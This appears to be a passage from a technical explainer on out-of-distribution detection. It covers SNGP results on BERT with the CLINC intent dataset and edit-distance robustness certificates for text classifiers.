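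To test detection on text, Liu and colleagues applied SNGP to BERT, a transformer that learned general features of language by filling in missing words. The networks had to recognise what a user wants from a digital assistant. The CLINC dataset has 150 kinds of request, with 150 training sentences each, plus 1,500 requests that fall outside all of them. For example, an assistant built for weather and banking should decline a request for a recipe. Liu and colleagues trained the networks only on requests of the 150 kinds.

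The table gives averages over ten training runs. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also measures detection, but it depends on the relative sizes of the two groups.

| Network | AUROC | AUPR | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.897 | 0.757 | 10.4 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.922 | 0.733 | 17.4 ms |
| Gaussian process only | 0.941 | 0.831 | 18.9 ms |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 | 0.880 | 17.4 ms |
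| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.964 | 0.862 | 84.5 ms |

Adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process raised the AUROC by 0.028, which cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 5.9% to 3.1%. The same addition gained at most 0.011 in SNGP's image tests. SNGP took about a fifth as long as the ensemble and its AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests was 0.005 higher, although this difference is smaller than the spread between runs. The benefit of spectral normalisation is less clear without the Gaussian process, because AUROC rose but AUPR fell.

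This result is weaker support for distance preservation than it appears, because Liu and colleagues constrained only one layer of BERT. They applied spectral normalisation, with a bound of 0.95, to the pooler, which processes the vector used for classification. They left the hidden transformer layers unconstrained because they considered BERT's pre-trained features already good at preserving distances.

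The experiment does not test a bi-Lipschitz transformer. The hidden layers contain ordinary attention, so there is no finite limit on how much they can stretch distances when inputs are unbounded. The pooler is not a residual block, so a spectral norm below 1 limits how much it stretches distances but not how much it shrinks them. The constraint may have helped by preventing training from exaggerating the few directions that separate the classes, but the experiment did not measure this.

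Liu and colleagues also trained SNGP with a smaller step size and for 40 passes through the data, compared with the 150 they list for the original BERT. If the ordinary network in the table used the longer schedule, the difference in training could explain part of its disadvantage.

### Pre-trained features and current benchmarks

If BERT's features already preserve useful distances, pre-training may provide some of the benefit that a Lipschitz constraint gives a network trained from scratch. Liu and colleagues left open whether pre-training improves detection by making networks closer to bi-Lipschitz or in some other way. Pre-training on varied data can preserve distinctions that the later task does not need, but fine-tuning can discard them, and pre-training does not limit how much the network can shrink distances between inputs.

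The earlier image experiments also suggest that pre-trained features matter. Starting DUE from ImageNet weights improved detection more than spectral normalisation did in the SNGP and DDU tests, although the networks and datasets differed, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Training with DINOv2's features as an extra target also helped. Neither change imposes a Lipschitz constraint. Near OOD inputs remain difficult even for recent methods, as the results on NINCO and CIFAR-100 showed.

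The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* recommends standard suites such as OpenOOD for independent comparisons. Its own qualitative ratings for OOD detection give DUQ, DDU and DUE the top grade, along with ensembles, and place SNGP between medium and high. These ratings combine results from studies with different networks and datasets, so they do not rank the methods directly. The joint grade for DUQ, DDU and DUE is also based mainly on the DDU paper by Mukhoti and colleagues, in which DUQ performed poorly, so it suits DDU better than DUQ.

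### What does distance mean for text?

A small perturbation to an image can change every pixel value slightly, but words are discrete, so text cannot be perturbed in the same way. A transformer's token vectors have Euclidean distances between them, but most points between two token vectors do not correspond to any text. A certificate that covers only small changes to these vectors may therefore cover no text except the original.

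Edit distance compares the texts directly. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For example, "cat" and "cart" are one edit apart. The Lipschitz condition works with edit distance as well. If each class score changes by at most L per edit, the gap between two scores changes by at most 2L, so a margin M protects the prediction against k edits whenever

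2 · L · k < M.

With M = 1.1 and L = 0.2, the certificate covers two edits. Checking every text within two edits would take much longer, because a 30-character text over a 27-symbol alphabet has about 1,600 neighbours within one edit and more than a million within two.

Such a bound is easy to derive for a simple convolutional text classifier. Suppose each class score is the sum of a function with values between 0 and 1, applied to every window of three consecutive characters. A substitution changes at most three windows. An insertion adds up to three new windows and removes up to two old ones, and a deletion does the reverse. Each score therefore changes by at most 3 per edit, whatever the length of the text. The margin between two scores can shrink by at most 6 per edit, or 18 over three edits, so a margin of 20 guarantees that no three edits change the prediction.

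Comparing token vectors position by position does not give this result, because one insertion at the start shifts every later token. The Euclidean distance can then be large even though the edit distance is 1. Attention makes a similar bound harder to get because each output depends on every token rather than a few neighbours.

Edit distance, like pixel distance, can be a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to a sentence takes four character edits, including the space, and can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase may take dozens of edits and leave the meaning unchanged. The same problem affects out-of-distribution detection. For a banking assistant, "What is my bank balance?" is a familiar request and "What is my work-life balance?" is out of scope, though they differ by only one phrase. "How much money do I have?" shares far less wording with the familiar request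 but asks for the same thing.
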